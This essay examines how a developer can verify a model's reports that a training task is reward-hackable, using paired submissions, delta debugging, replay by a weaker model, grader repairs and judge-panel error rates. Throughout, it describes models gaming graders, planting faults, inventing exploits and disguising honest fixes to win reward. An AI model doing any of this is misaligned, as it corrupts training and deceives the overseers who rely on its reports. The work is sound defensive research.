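A sound grader can also produce the result that a report predicts. Suppose the model writes a correct program that sorts from smallest to largest, then makes a copy with one comparison reversed. The original passes and the copy fails. They differ by one character, and the report claims that the grader passes any program with a "less than" sign in that line. But the grader is working properly, since the original passes because that character makes it sort in the right order.

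A judge would probably notice this in a five-line program but might miss it in a longer one with misleading names and comments. The counterexample proves that the passing submission is wrong, because a correct sorting program sorts every input correctly. A counterexample to the control would not show a flaw in the grader, since a sound grader should fail the control.

A model can produce a pair like this without meaning to deceive anyone. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. When the model wasn't shown the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference solution, and it named one of them a "minimal true fix". When it could see the start of the reference and knew to avoid it, only 6 of 141 were. For a small fault, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct repair. These were single patches, but a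 model could turn one into a pair just by removing the line that made the repair.

A model could also damage a correct program on purpose. Suppose its program sorts every list correctly except those that begin with 7,777, and none of the grader's lists do. The grader then passes a program that a counterexample shows is wrong, and it rejects a control that spoils every list. But any grader with a limited number of test lists would miss a flaw like this, so a model could file the same report on almost any task it can solve.

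The developer can guard against this by choosing some of the inputs. On random lists of different numbers, a program that repeats the minimum is wrong every time, while the damaged program is almost never wrong. The judge can reject a submission that gets nearly all ordinary inputs right, because it isn't plainly wrong. The rule also excludes some useful reports, because a rare input can matter a great deal. For example, one of the wrong solutions Rajan found in training data was a component that issued login tokens but no longer checked whether the connection was secure. It could be dangerous even if it handled ordinary requests correctly.

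Unlike an invented exploit, one of these pairs requires the model to solve the task first, which it does with probability s. If the judge accepts the pair with probability j, the average reward is sjB, compared with s for submitting the solution honestly. With no penalty and no second attempt, faking earns a higher average reward whenever jB is above 1, however hard the task is. At B = 1.1, a judge who catches one such pair in ten is enough to remove the incentive to fake. At B = 2, the judge has to catch at least half of them, which is another reason to be careful with large rewards.

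### Graders with random results

Some graders sometimes pass bad work by chance. The result of a speed test can depend on how busy the machine is, and a language model used as a grader samples its output, so it may grade the same answer differently each time. Suppose that any bad submission has a 5% chance of passing. If the difference between the two submissions has no effect, the exploit submission will still pass while the control fails in 4.75% of trials (0.05 × 0.95).

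That is well above the 0.9% limit for a task that honest attempts pass one time in a hundred. But if the developer runs both submissions three times and requires the pass/fail result every time, chance alone will produce it in only about 0.01% of cases (0.0475³).

The developer has to make these runs after receiving the report, because a model that can use the grader beforehand could try meaningless pairs until one worked, then report it. With twenty pairs, it would have a 62% chance of finding at least one that worked. The chance that the pair it chose would also work in all three fresh runs is 0.01%.

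Requiring agreement every time also rejects some true reports. If a real exploit passes nine times in ten and the control fails 95% of the time, one trial gives pass/fail 85.5% of the time, and three in a row do so 63% of the time. Reporting is a better choice than using an exploit this reliable only if at least 82% of true reports are accepted, so this rule would favor cheating. A majority rule works better. If the developer runs the pair five times and requires pass/fail in at least three, the rule accepts about 98% of real exploits and about 0.1% of meaningless pairs. This takes ten runs of the grader instead of six.

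Repetition reduces only the errors that vary from run to run. A grader that stores its verdicts or reuses the same random seed will repeat a lucky pass on every run. The developer therefore has to clear the stored verdicts and change the seed.

There isn't much evidence on how random real graders are. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why AI agents fail tests, reports no variation in 225 repeat gradings of reference solutions across 72 judge-graded environments. But those solutions were correct, and a grader may be more consistent on good work than on bad. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, points to a reason for more variation: when a submission must satisfy every item on a list to pass, a changed verdict on one item can change the result. A developer can measure this variation for a particular task by grading a few bad submissions several times.

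Training produces many similar submissions, so a developer can look for suspicious pairs without waiting for a model to report an exploit. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers searched groups of attempts for "inconsistent grades on identical or closely similar patches", among other signs of trouble. Different grades for identical patches suggest a random grader or an unstable test machine. Different grades for nearly identical patches may come from an exploit or from a line that really fixed the fault.

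### Shrinking the difference automatically

A model that has found an exploit may be unable to identify which part of its submission is responsible. It might submit two programs that differ by forty lines when only one of those lines matters. Software engineers have long had the same problem with bug reports, and *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes an automatic solution called delta debugging.

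Their procedure starts with one input that makes a program crash and another that doesn't. It divides the difference between them into parts and tests versions that contain only some of the parts. A version that crashes the program replaces the crashing input, and one that doesn't replaces the harmless input, so each replacement makes the two inputs more alike. When the tests give no clear answer, the procedure tries smaller parts. It stops when it can't remove any single piece of the remaining difference.

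To use this on paired submissions, the developer looks for the change that produces a pass rather than a crash. Suppose the faulty sorting grader uses a list of eight numbers, the smallest of which is 1. The control returns eight zeros and the exploit submission returns eight ones, so the outputs differ in all eight places.

| Test | Output | Grader | Places that could still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
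| Start | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 and 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | Fails the first, passes the second | 1 to 8 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | Passes | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | Fails | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | Fails | 1 |

The first test passes, so its output becomes the new exploit submission, and the last four places no longer matter. The other two tests fail, so each output in turn becomes the new control. After three tests, the pair consists of 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, which fails, and 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, which passes. They differ only in the first number, which matches the report. The pair also rules out the other explanation, that the grader checks whether every number in the output appears in the input, because the passing output contains four zeros and the input contains none.

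Each test here halved the difference. When every test gives a clear result, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the size of the difference, so a difference of 100 lines would take about seven tests. The number rises when the exploit needs several lines together, or when many of the intermediate versions don't run. In the worst case, a difference of n pieces takes n² + 3n tests, which is 10,300 for 100 lines. A version that crashes should count as unclear rather than as a fail, because otherwise the procedure may identify a line that merely keeps the program running.

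Zeller and Hildebrandt also describe a procedure for simplifying a single input until every remaining piece is necessary. They used it on a crash in the Mozilla browser, cutting 95 recorded user actions to 3 and an 896-line web page to one line. This took 139 automatic tests and 35 minutes on a computer of the time. Narrowing the difference between two inputs usually takes fewer tests than simplifying one of them. For a program that crashed the GCC compiler, simplifying took 731 tests and narrowing the difference took 59.

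The faster method can leave out part of the cause. In a program called flex, the researchers narrowed the difference to one character, but both inputs contained more than 7,800 other characters. The crash happened because the input was too long for the memory set aside for it, so that character mattered only because of all the others. A judge who looked only at the difference would have missed this. Dearnaley's requirements address this by asking for short submissions as well as a small difference. To meet both requirements, a developer could simplify the exploit submission first and then narrow the difference.

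Shrinking can also turn one problem into another without anyone noticing. When the researchers checked only whether the text formatter nroff crashed, the procedure cut an input of 1,000 characters to 2, but those 2 characters caused a different crash. When they also required the crash to happen at the same point in the program, 60 characters remained. Similarly, removing lines from an exploit submission could produce a version that passes by means of a different exploit, or even one that does the task. The developer can guard against versions that do the task by running the counterexample at each step and keeping a passing version only if it still gives the wrong answer. The judge has to check for a different exploit by comparing the final pair with the description.

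If the developer runs this procedure, the model no longer has to produce a nearly identical pair by itself, so the developer is more likely to accept an honest model's report. But the developer has to run the grader more often. This hardly matters for a script that finishes in a second, but for a large software project whose tests take ten minutes, sixty runs take ten hours.

### Whether comparison helps a judge

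Nobody seems to have tested how well a model judges pairs of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, ICML 2026), which introduces TRACE, a benchmark of 517 trajectories. Each trajectory is a record of a coding assistant's conversation with a user and its use of tools. In 249 of them the assistant works honestly. The others contain one or more of 54 kinds of reward hacking, such as deleting tests or padding code with comments.

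All the trajectories are artificial. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, and three software engineers reviewed them, keeping about 81%. The researchers then asked several models to find the reward hacking. They showed the models either one trajectory at a time or a group of 5 or 10, of which 25%, 50% or 90% were honest.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups. These are macro F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers call them detection rates, but 63% is not the share of exploits the model caught. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from comparison, improving by 34 percentage points with groups of ten. On single trajectories, it had raised no false alarms but missed many exploits.

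Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well the models identified the kind of reward hacking. This score improved by about 35% when the group grew from one trajectory to five, and by less from five to ten. The models did better when more of the trajectories in the group were free of reward hacking. Comparison with normal work therefore seems to help, much as a control does.

These comparisons used shuffled groups of long conversations, averaging 26 messages each, rather than paired submissions, and the models had to find the exploits without a report to guide them. A judge of paired submissions should have a much easier task, because it gets two short programs, the grader's verdict on each, and an explanation. The instructions may also account for part of the improvement. The paper gives one detection prompt, with instructions to compare several trajectories and pick out the unusual ones.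 If the researchers also used it for single trajectories, it was poorly suited to that condition.

The benchmark also suggests which exploits a judge can confirm most easily. Models identified the kind of exploit well when it involved tampering with tests or writing code for particular test cases, scoring between 0.6 and 0.95. A short pair of submissions can usually demonstrate these exploits. Scores fell to between 0 and 0.4 for exploits that depend on the purpose of the task, such as dressing up the code's style or using leaked information.

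## Repeating the exploit and repairing the grader

Several explanations may fit the same pair of submissions, so a developer can test the model's explanation further in two ways. If the explanation is right, another model should be able to use the exploit after reading the report, and fixing the part of the grader that the report describes as faulty should stop the exploit from working.

### A second model follows the report

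A commenter on the August 2026 proposal suggested a form of replay that relies very little on a judge's opinion. The model writes instructions for using the exploit, and the developer gives them to a weaker model. The report succeeds if the weaker model scores much higher on a random subset of the training tasks than it would without the instructions, and if it agrees that they describe an exploit.

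In the sorting example, the weaker model would read that the grader checks only the output's length and first number, and write a program that repeats the smallest number. For the slow numerical program, it would read where the results are stored and copy them.

The second model should be weak because a strong one might pass by doing the task. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to pass the tests for various computing tasks without doing the tasks as intended. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 1,119 times by cheating and 1,027 times by doing the task honestly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the task honestly in only 38 of its 1,533 passes. So a pass doesn't prove that a model used an exploit, even when it was told to cheat.

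A few attempts are enough if the task is hard for the weaker model. Suppose it passes one time in ten without a report and eight times in ten with a report of a real exploit. A rule that requires at least three passes in five attempts would accept about 94% of true reports and about 0.9% of worthless ones. On a task that the weaker model passes half the time without a report, the same rule would accept half of the worthless reports.

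Replay uses more computing than a pair of submissions because a model has to attempt the task again each time, so it makes sense to try the pair first. If one attempt takes an hour, five attempts with the report and five without it take ten hours of machine time.

### Comparisons that a replay needs

The weaker model's score can rise for reasons other than the reported exploit. The instruction to cheat might lead the model to find its own exploit, or the report might contain good advice about the task. A developer can separate these effects by running the same model under four conditions.

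| What the second model gets | What its pass rate includes |
|---|---|
| The task alone | Passes it would have earned anyway |
| The task and an instruction to cheat | Exploits it finds by itself |
| The task and the report without the passage on the exploit | Help from the rest of the report |
| The task and the whole report | All of the above and the reported exploit |

The August discussion includes only the comparison between the task alone and the whole report. The other conditions catch a report that combines an invented exploit with useful advice, but they don't catch an honest solution presented as an exploit, which Stiel warned about. The weaker model would follow the description and pass, and it might agree that it had cheated, especially if the instructions told it to. To rule this out, the developer has to use a counterexample to show that the weaker model's answer is wrong, as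 with paired submissions.

Another solution, which the commenter suggested for exploits that work on any task, is to use a task that nobody can pass honestly. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark of this kind, ImpossibleBench. Its tests contradict the task descriptions, so a program that does what the description asks will fail, and any pass must come from cheating.

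Impossible tasks are useful for testing exploits that bypass the comparison with the right answer, such as copying the stored results, but not exploits that rely on a weak comparison. Suppose the developer makes the sorting task impossible by requiring the output for the list 3, 1, 2 to start with 7. The program that repeats the smallest number would return 1, 1, 1 and fail, even though it exploits a real flaw in the original grader.

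Many exploits also work on only one task. Bercovich and colleagues found that those in their collection were specific to each task rather than to the software that runs the tests. Testing such an exploit on a random subset of tasks would make a true report look false. The commenter would let the model say which tasks its exploit works on. A dishonest model could then choose easy tasks, so the developer has to run the weaker model on the same tasks without the report.

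#### Evidence that written instructions are enough

Biddulph and Carroll's *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* gives some support for replay. They tested their instruction-rewriting procedure in three settings with flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by following the hint. When a language model deleted the passages about cheating from the optimised instructions, cheating fell and honest performance generally improved. In a few cases, the remaining text still led to some cheating, so a developer who deletes the exploit from a report has to check what is left.

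The same work shows two ways a true report could fail replay. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions produced as much reward as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. In an early version of one setting, the model often used the exploit before anyone had changed its instructions. A replay with that model might show little improvement, because the model was already cheating in the comparison run without the report.

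In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to a replay. They told three models to cheat on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In some attempts, they also gave the models written descriptions of eight published exploit strategies. They then moved each grader into a separate container (an isolated computing environment), where the models couldn't tamper with it directly, and repeated the test. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded by cheating.

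| Model | Original grader, no strategies | Original grader, eight strategies | Separate grader, no strategies | Separate grader, eight strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 19.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 19.9% | 3.3% |

The descriptions helped Sol and Opus 5 a great deal while the exploits worked. Once the graders were separate, all three models did worse with the descriptions than without them, presumably because they wasted attempts on exploits that no longer worked. Replaying an exploit to check a report relies on this difference, since a report should help only if it is true.

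The descriptions didn't raise Gemini's success rate per attempt, although they clearly helped the other models. A developer who used Gemini for the replay might therefore have rejected true reports. Before relying on a second model, the developer should test whether it can follow reports of known exploits. The descriptions also gave general strategies to strong models, whereas a replay would give a weaker model a report about a particular task.

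A real exploit may also give a model no advantage if the task has easier ones. On a KernelBench task, which involves writing faster programs for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 62% of attempts when it had to use a particular published strategy and 76% when it could choose its own. In that case, the replay would still show that the task needs repair, but it wouldn't confirm the report.

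### When the model's demonstration fails

In *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, Dearnaley reserves replay for reports whose demonstration has failed. The developer gives the report and the task to a variant of the model specially trained in reward hacking. If this variant passes, judges decide whether it used the reported exploit or a different one, and they accept the report only if the methods match.

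A skilled cheater is more likely than a weak model to reproduce an exploit from a clumsy but true report, so honest models lose fewer rewards. But its success is weaker evidence that the report is true, because it may have been able to cheat without the report. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asked models to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Models passed by faking the installed software, the running program, or the command that lists the screen sizes. If the report described faking the running program but the cheater faked the command, the developer would know that the task was faulty, but not that the report was true.

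The fallback could also encourage vague reports. A model could claim that "the tests can be fooled" and leave the cheater to work out how. Almost any exploit would match that description. The developer could prevent this by rejecting reports that don't name a specific flaw, or by running the cheater without the report to see whether the report helps.

When a report is rejected, Dearnaley would have the judges compare the report with the model's second attempt at the task. If the model tried to cheat in the way it had described, it would receive a severe penalty. If the attempt succeeded, the developer would also treat the task as exploitable, since the model would have confirmed its own report. Dearnaley doesn't say whether the model should get any credit for reporting the exploit before using it.

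### Changing the grader instead of the answer

Paired submissions test different answers on the same grader. In a repair, the developer instead changes the grader and reruns the submission that uses the exploit. The developer also has to run honest solutions through the new grader, because a grader that rejects everything would also stop the exploit.

The table shows two possible repairs to the faulty sorting grader.

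| Program | Original grader | Repair: compare the output with the sorted list | Repair: reject any repeated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the smallest number | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Sorts correctly | Passes | Passes | Fails on lists such as 4, 1, 4 |

Both repairs stop the exploit, but the ban on repeated numbers also rejects correct programs. A developer wouldn't notice this if the lists they used to test correct programs contained no repeated numbers.

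To test the explanation, the developer should change only the part of the grader that the report describes as faulty. If the developer replaced the whole grader with a better one, the wrong answer would fail, but the developer wouldn't learn why the old grader had passed it. A repair can also be too narrow. If the repaired grader rejects only the exact submission in the report, a slightly different version will still pass.

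Repeating the exploit after a repair can show that the repair is too narrow. The August commenter suggested that a model could attach its own repair to the report. The developer would show a model the repair and the instructions for the exploit, and ask it to exploit the task again. The repair works if the model's score no longer rises. Letting a model edit its own grader is risky, because the edit could introduce a new exploit. The commenter's safer alternative is for the model to write brief advice for a trusted model to carry out, while the developer monitors the advice for anything suspicious.

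A developer has to repair the grader after any true report, so using the repair as a test takes little extra work in those cases. The work is wasted if the report is false, which is another reason to run the paired submissions first.

#### One answer, two graders

EleutherAI's *Djinn* (2025) provides programming problems, each with a secure grader and a deliberately flawed one. The latest set has 741 problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem must have a reference solution that passes both graders and an exploit that passes only the flawed one. A further check confirms that the flawed grader rejects other kinds of exploit.

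A developer can score an answer with both graders and subtract the secure grader's score from the flawed grader's. The gap is 0 for a correct answer, which passes both, and 1 for an answer that relies on the exploit. But EleutherAI found that honest answers with bugs could also produce a gap, because some of the flawed graders had too few tests. These answers accounted for many of the apparent exploits in one training run. A gap therefore shows that the flawed grader passed a wrong answer, but not which flaw allowed it to pass.

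If developers had a secure grader for every task, they could train with it and wouldn't need the model to report exploits. The problems, which EleutherAI built to study how reward hacking emerges, would be more useful for testing a reporting scheme, because the developer already knows which exploit a true report should describe.

Developers can also look for flaws in a grader before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends comparing a permissive version of the grader with a stricter one and inspecting the answers they grade differently. Its experiments cover mathematics, code and structured commands to software tools.

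### Why a repair needs its own tests

A model that reads a repair can easily miss that it doesn't work. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits in 11 software tasks, and a model acting as judge approved the repairs for 10 of them. When Rajan ran the tests on the reference solutions, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution. One expected a function to decode HTML symbols when its purpose is to encode them. The judge had correctly identified what the tests were meant to check, but missed that many of them would reject correct code.

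Rajan then required every new test to accept the reference solution before it went to the judge, and let the model try again after a failure. With these changes, repairs for 9 of the 11 tasks passed both checks, compared with only 3 without the retries.

One reference solution isn't enough to test a repaired grader, because honest solutions can take many forms. Zhong and colleagues discovered this when they automated the process. In their system, one model attacks the grader, another repairs it, and the system checks that an honest solution still passes before the attacker tries again. For KernelBench, they used only the reference solution for this check.

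On the KernelBench task the researchers tested, the repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate to zero both at cheating (from 76%) and at honest work (from 98%). The repairs had disabled a standard function for loading custom graphics code, which the reference solution never used but most honest solutions needed. After the researchers had a model relax the excessive restrictions, honest solutions again passed 98% of the time and the attacks still failed.

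This accident shows how a repair could appear to confirm a false report. If a model had reported the standard loading function as an exploit, a repair that blocked the function would have stopped the supposed exploit, and the reference solution would still have passed. The developer would then have rewarded the model for a report that made the grader worse. Testing the repair on a varied collection of honest solutions would have prevented this.

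To check whether repaired graders still accepted honest solutions on Terminal Bench, Zhong and colleagues had a model attempt each task afresh. Across 77 tasks, repairs reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at cheating from 39% to 17%, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, the new tests compared part of a statistical program with a reference version and rejected legitimate changes to the method.

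Some graders can't be repaired by changing their tests. One task asked the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no test run there can detect whether the model overwrote the file first. If a model reported that it could pass by only deleting the file, the report would be true, but the developer couldn't confirm it by repairing the tests.

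### What the attack and repair studies measured

Before making any repairs, Zhong and colleagues looked for exploits in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. They told three models, which couldn't see the graders, to pass the tasks without doing them. A judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as cheating. They counted 323 tasks, or 16%, as exploitable. They manually checked the first 49 tasks on which the judge had found cheating, and found no false positives.

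If those 49 tasks were typical, the true rate of false positives could still be as high as about 6%. The manual check also didn't look for cheating that the judge had mistaken for honest work. But the audit is good evidence that a model can confirm exploits on a large scale when it has a passing attempt and a record of how the attacker produced it.

Zeng and colleagues report the same 3,632 cheating attempts but count 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. The task totals differ because the benchmarks share 108 tasks, which the larger total counts twice. That overlap doesn't explain why the counts of exploitable tasks differ. Both papers count 238 in a benchmark called SETA, but Zhong and colleagues count 85 in the Terminal Bench family and Zeng and colleagues count 171. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, their counts are 13 and 47 out of 89 tasks. Bercovich and colleagues give a third count,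 331, for the same collection of attempts. The percentages are best read as rough estimates.

Zeng and colleagues checked their repairs in three ways. A model reviewed each change to confirm that it didn't weaken the task or alter its meaning. The system then ran known good solutions through the new grader. Finally, a model that hadn't seen the reference solution or the grader attempted the task from scratch. In one case, all 11 known solutions passed, but the fresh attempt failed because the new grader ignored a file that it needed. The repairing model corrected the mistake on its next try.

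The researchers used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to make the Terminal Bench repairs and tested the repairs against stronger models. The table gives per-attempt results on the 102 tasks for Claude Opus 5, which had no descriptions of known exploits in these attempts.

| State of the graders | Honest attempts that pass | Successful cheating, grader hidden | Successful cheating, grader visible |
|---|---|---|---|
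| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate container and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Same, without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The checks preserved almost all of the honest passes but allowed somewhat more cheating to succeed. The estimated cost was $1.45 per task, not counting some of the calls to judges and reviewers. A developer could afford that for occasional reports, though the cost would add up if a model filed many false ones.

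The 63.1% shows that stopping one exploit doesn't make a grader secure. On one KernelBench task, the attacker first overwrote the stored answers. After a repair, it read them instead. Later it did the calculation once and reused the result whenever the grader timed it, which worked because the grader kept supplying the same input. The task needed five repairs before three attacks in a row failed. If a repair stops the reported exploit, a developer can accept the report but shouldn't assume that the task has no other exploits.

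Either the hidden or the visible grader could be the better guide to training. Zhong and colleagues treat access to the grader as an extra advantage for the attacker because, they argue, a model in training sees only the task and its surroundings. But in reinforcement learning, a model can also learn from its rewards which attempts the grader accepts. Over many attempts, it could learn about flaws that it would be unlikely to find in three tries. The rate with a hidden grader may therefore underestimate the risk in a long training run.

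Neither study rewarded a model for reporting an exploit. The attackers followed an instruction to cheat, and the repairing models saw evidence from the attacks rather than a report. The attackers had no reason to invent exploits or to disguise honest solutions as cheating, so the results don't show how well these checks would resist a model rewarded for doing either. Zeng and colleagues leave using their method during reinforcement learning to future work.

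### Rewards for proven flaws in contests and security

Programming contests have long rewarded people for proving that a program is wrong. On the contest website Codeforces, participants can earn extra points with a "hack", an input that makes a rival's program give a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic check for hacks. A script confirms that the input follows the problem's rules. The rival's program and a correct solution then both run on it, and the hack succeeds if their answers differ. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems, so the approach works on a large scale.

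A "hack" shows that a program is wrong. If the program had already passed all the official tests, the "hack" also proves that those tests missed something, which is closer to what a report has to do, namely show that a grader is wrong.

Finding these inputs can be much harder than checking them. In early 2025, the best model that Sinha and colleagues tested could solve almost half of the problems but found a failing input for fewer than 9% of the wrong programs. The researchers had removed programs that random inputs could easily break, and newer models may do much better. Finding a failing input is also easier for a model reporting an exploit, because it writes the wrong answer itself and can choose an obvious mistake.

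These rewards may also have led some contest participants to plant faults. Sinha and colleagues found 21 programs, about 6% of those they examined, with deliberate faults that appeared only when the input contained a particular unlikely number. They suspect that the programmers meant these faults as bait for other participants. A model could similarly damage a task's files and report the damage as an exploit, so the developer should run every demonstration and replay on a fresh copy of the task.

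*Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) describes training tasks in which a model has to submit a proof of vulnerability, such as an input that crashes a program. The grader runs the input instead of judging an explanation. The proof has to match the claim, since a crash shows that a program has a fault but not that an attacker can control it.

Brumley also has to deal with duplicates, because two different inputs may trigger the same flaw. His graders group crashes by the sequence of functions running at the time. A reporting scheme could use repairs to find duplicates. If a narrow repair for one report also stops the exploit in another, the two reports probably describe the same flaw.

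Even a carefully prepared task can have flaws its designers don't know about. Brumley says half of the hand-made challenges in one major security competition contained unknown vulnerabilities, although the organisers had spent $60 million on the contest's design. Developers should expect some reports of flaws to be true even for tasks they had believed secure, and should test the evidence before punishing the model.

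Security contests also offer a way to prove exploits that produce correct answers, which have no counterexample. In a capture-the-flag contest, participants prove they have broken into a system by returning a secret text hidden there. A commenter on the August proposal suggested that simple software, rather than a judge, could confirm reports of access that a model shouldn't have. If a model reports that it can read the stored results of the numerical program, the developer can put a new random string in the same protected folder and ask for it. Returning the string proves that the model can read the folder, whether or not its answer to the task is correct.

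## The judge's verdict, its error rates and what follows

After all the automated tests have run, a judge still has to read the report and decide whether both submissions plainly fail at the task, whether the difference between them matches the description, and whether the developer intended the behaviour.

All of this is easy to judge for the faulty sorting grader. Neither program sorts anything, the changed expression is the one the report describes, and nobody who asks for a sorted list wants the smallest number repeated. Intent can be much harder to judge in other cases. Suppose the grader for the slow numerical program accepts any result within 0.1% of the stored one, and a model reports that it can pass by doing the arithmetic less precisely. Every run confirms this, but the developer may have set the tolerance to allow that shortcut. If the task description doesn't make this clear,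 the judge has to ask the developer.

A judge can also notice a fault and misjudge it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using language models to grade contract reviews and code. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained working passwords and silently discarded its errors, and praised the error handling as defensive. Four rewrites of the judge's instructions brought no improvement. Making it write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. A judge of exploit reports could easily write its reasons first too.

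### A committee that can ask questions

In *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, Dearnaley has several large models judge each report, with different prompts and the freedom to reason at length. They can question a copy of the reporting model, continued from the end of its report, and a human then confirms their conclusion. Dearnaley thinks this is practical for a developer because reports should be rare. He also expects that even a smaller model could judge a well-written report fairly reliably.

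Questions are most useful when the developer can test the answers. A judge could ask the model that reported the sorting grader whether the output 1, 0, 0 would pass for the list 3, 1, 2. If the grader checks only the length and the first number, that output would pass, and the developer can confirm this with one run. A model that invented its explanation would have to guess. Given five such yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely to be correct on each, it would get at least one wrong about 97% of the time.

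*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers indirect support for questioning. In its experiments on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), two copies of a model debated in front of a weaker model, and part of their reward depended on which one the weaker model declared the winner. The weaker model never changed during training, so a decline in the accuracy of its verdicts meant the debaters had learned to exploit it. Debate reduced this exploitation. Dearnaley's committee has questioners but no opponent, so rewarding a second copy of the model for finding faults in the report would match the experiments more closely.

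### When true reports are rare

Suppose 2% of reports are true, and a judge accepts 95% of true reports and 5% of false ones. Out of 1,000 reports, 20 are true and the judge accepts 19 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 false ones. Only 19 of the 68 accepted reports, or 28%, are true.

If three judges err independently, a majority vote accepts 99.3% of true reports and 0.7% of false ones, and 74% of accepted reports are true. Requiring all three to agree raises the share of accepted reports that are true to 99%, but only 86% of true reports are then accepted. That is barely above the 82% needed for reporting to earn a higher reward than a reliable exploit, which leaves almost no room for an honest model's own mistakes.

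The same judge also becomes less useful as the developer repairs exploits, because fewer are left to report. If only one report in 500 is true, fewer than 4% of the reports that a single judge accepts will be true. Under the August 2026 proposal, the model's prompt would include its recent record of accepted and rejected reports, so that the model can learn when the easy exploits have run out.

Running the paired submissions first can filter out most false reports before they reach the judge. The rule of five runs described earlier accepts about 98% of real exploits and 0.1% of meaningless pairs. Of 1,000 reports, about 20 true ones and one false one would reach the judge. But this calculation assumes that every false report contains a meaningless pair. Training will favour false reports that pass the runs, such as one based on a correct program altered to fail on one rare input, so the error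 rate that matters is the judge's rate on those reports.

#### Why similar judges make the same mistakes

Language models on a panel don't err independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

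As a simple model of how shared errors could affect reports, suppose that in 56% of cases the three judges all give the verdict one judge would have given, and in the rest they err independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.56.

| Who has to accept | True reports accepted, of 20 | False reports accepted, of 980 | Accepted reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 19.0 | 49.0 | 28% |
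| Two of three independent judges | 19.9 | 7.1 | 74% |
| All three independent judges | 17.1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Two of three correlated judges | 19.4 | 30.6 | 39% |
| All three correlated judges | 18.2 | 27.5 | 40% |

Correlated judges lose most of the benefit of a panel, and requiring them to be unanimous adds almost nothing.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help. Three of Google's Gemini models had an error correlation of 0.42 on the same pairs, lower than the 0.56 for the three models from different companies. Different prompts may not help either. Among ten judges built from smaller open models, those with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than those with different styles, which makes Dearnaley's committee less promising. Combining strong and weak models reduced the overlap in errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the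 panel's votes carried as much information as those of 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel was right slightly less often than the three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families, asked whether one sentence follows from another, together gave about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. The tests counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and people often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings. Questions about paired submissions usually have clearer answers, and nobody seems to have measured how often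 judges of exploit reports make the same mistakes.

### Measuring the judge's errors

The developer can use Dearnaley's secured tasks to estimate f, the chance that the judge accepts a false report. Any report about such a task should be false, so the developer counts how many the judge accepts. If the judge accepts none of 300, the developer can be 95% confident that f is below about 1%, because an f of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). For a task that honest attempts pass one time in a hundred, f has to stay below 0.9%. Showing that with the same confidence would take 332 reports without an acceptance.

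Collecting false reports could be slow. If the model files one on 1% of its attempts at secured tasks, collecting 300 would take about 30,000 attempts. The developer could instead tell a model to write false reports, but these may not resemble the ones that training ends up favouring.

A task might also have an exploit that nobody knows about. Dearnaley would count a task as secured only after models trained in reward hacking had failed to exploit it, even when the task was made harder. This reduces the risk, but a person should still check any accepted report on a secured task before the developer counts it as the judge's mistake.

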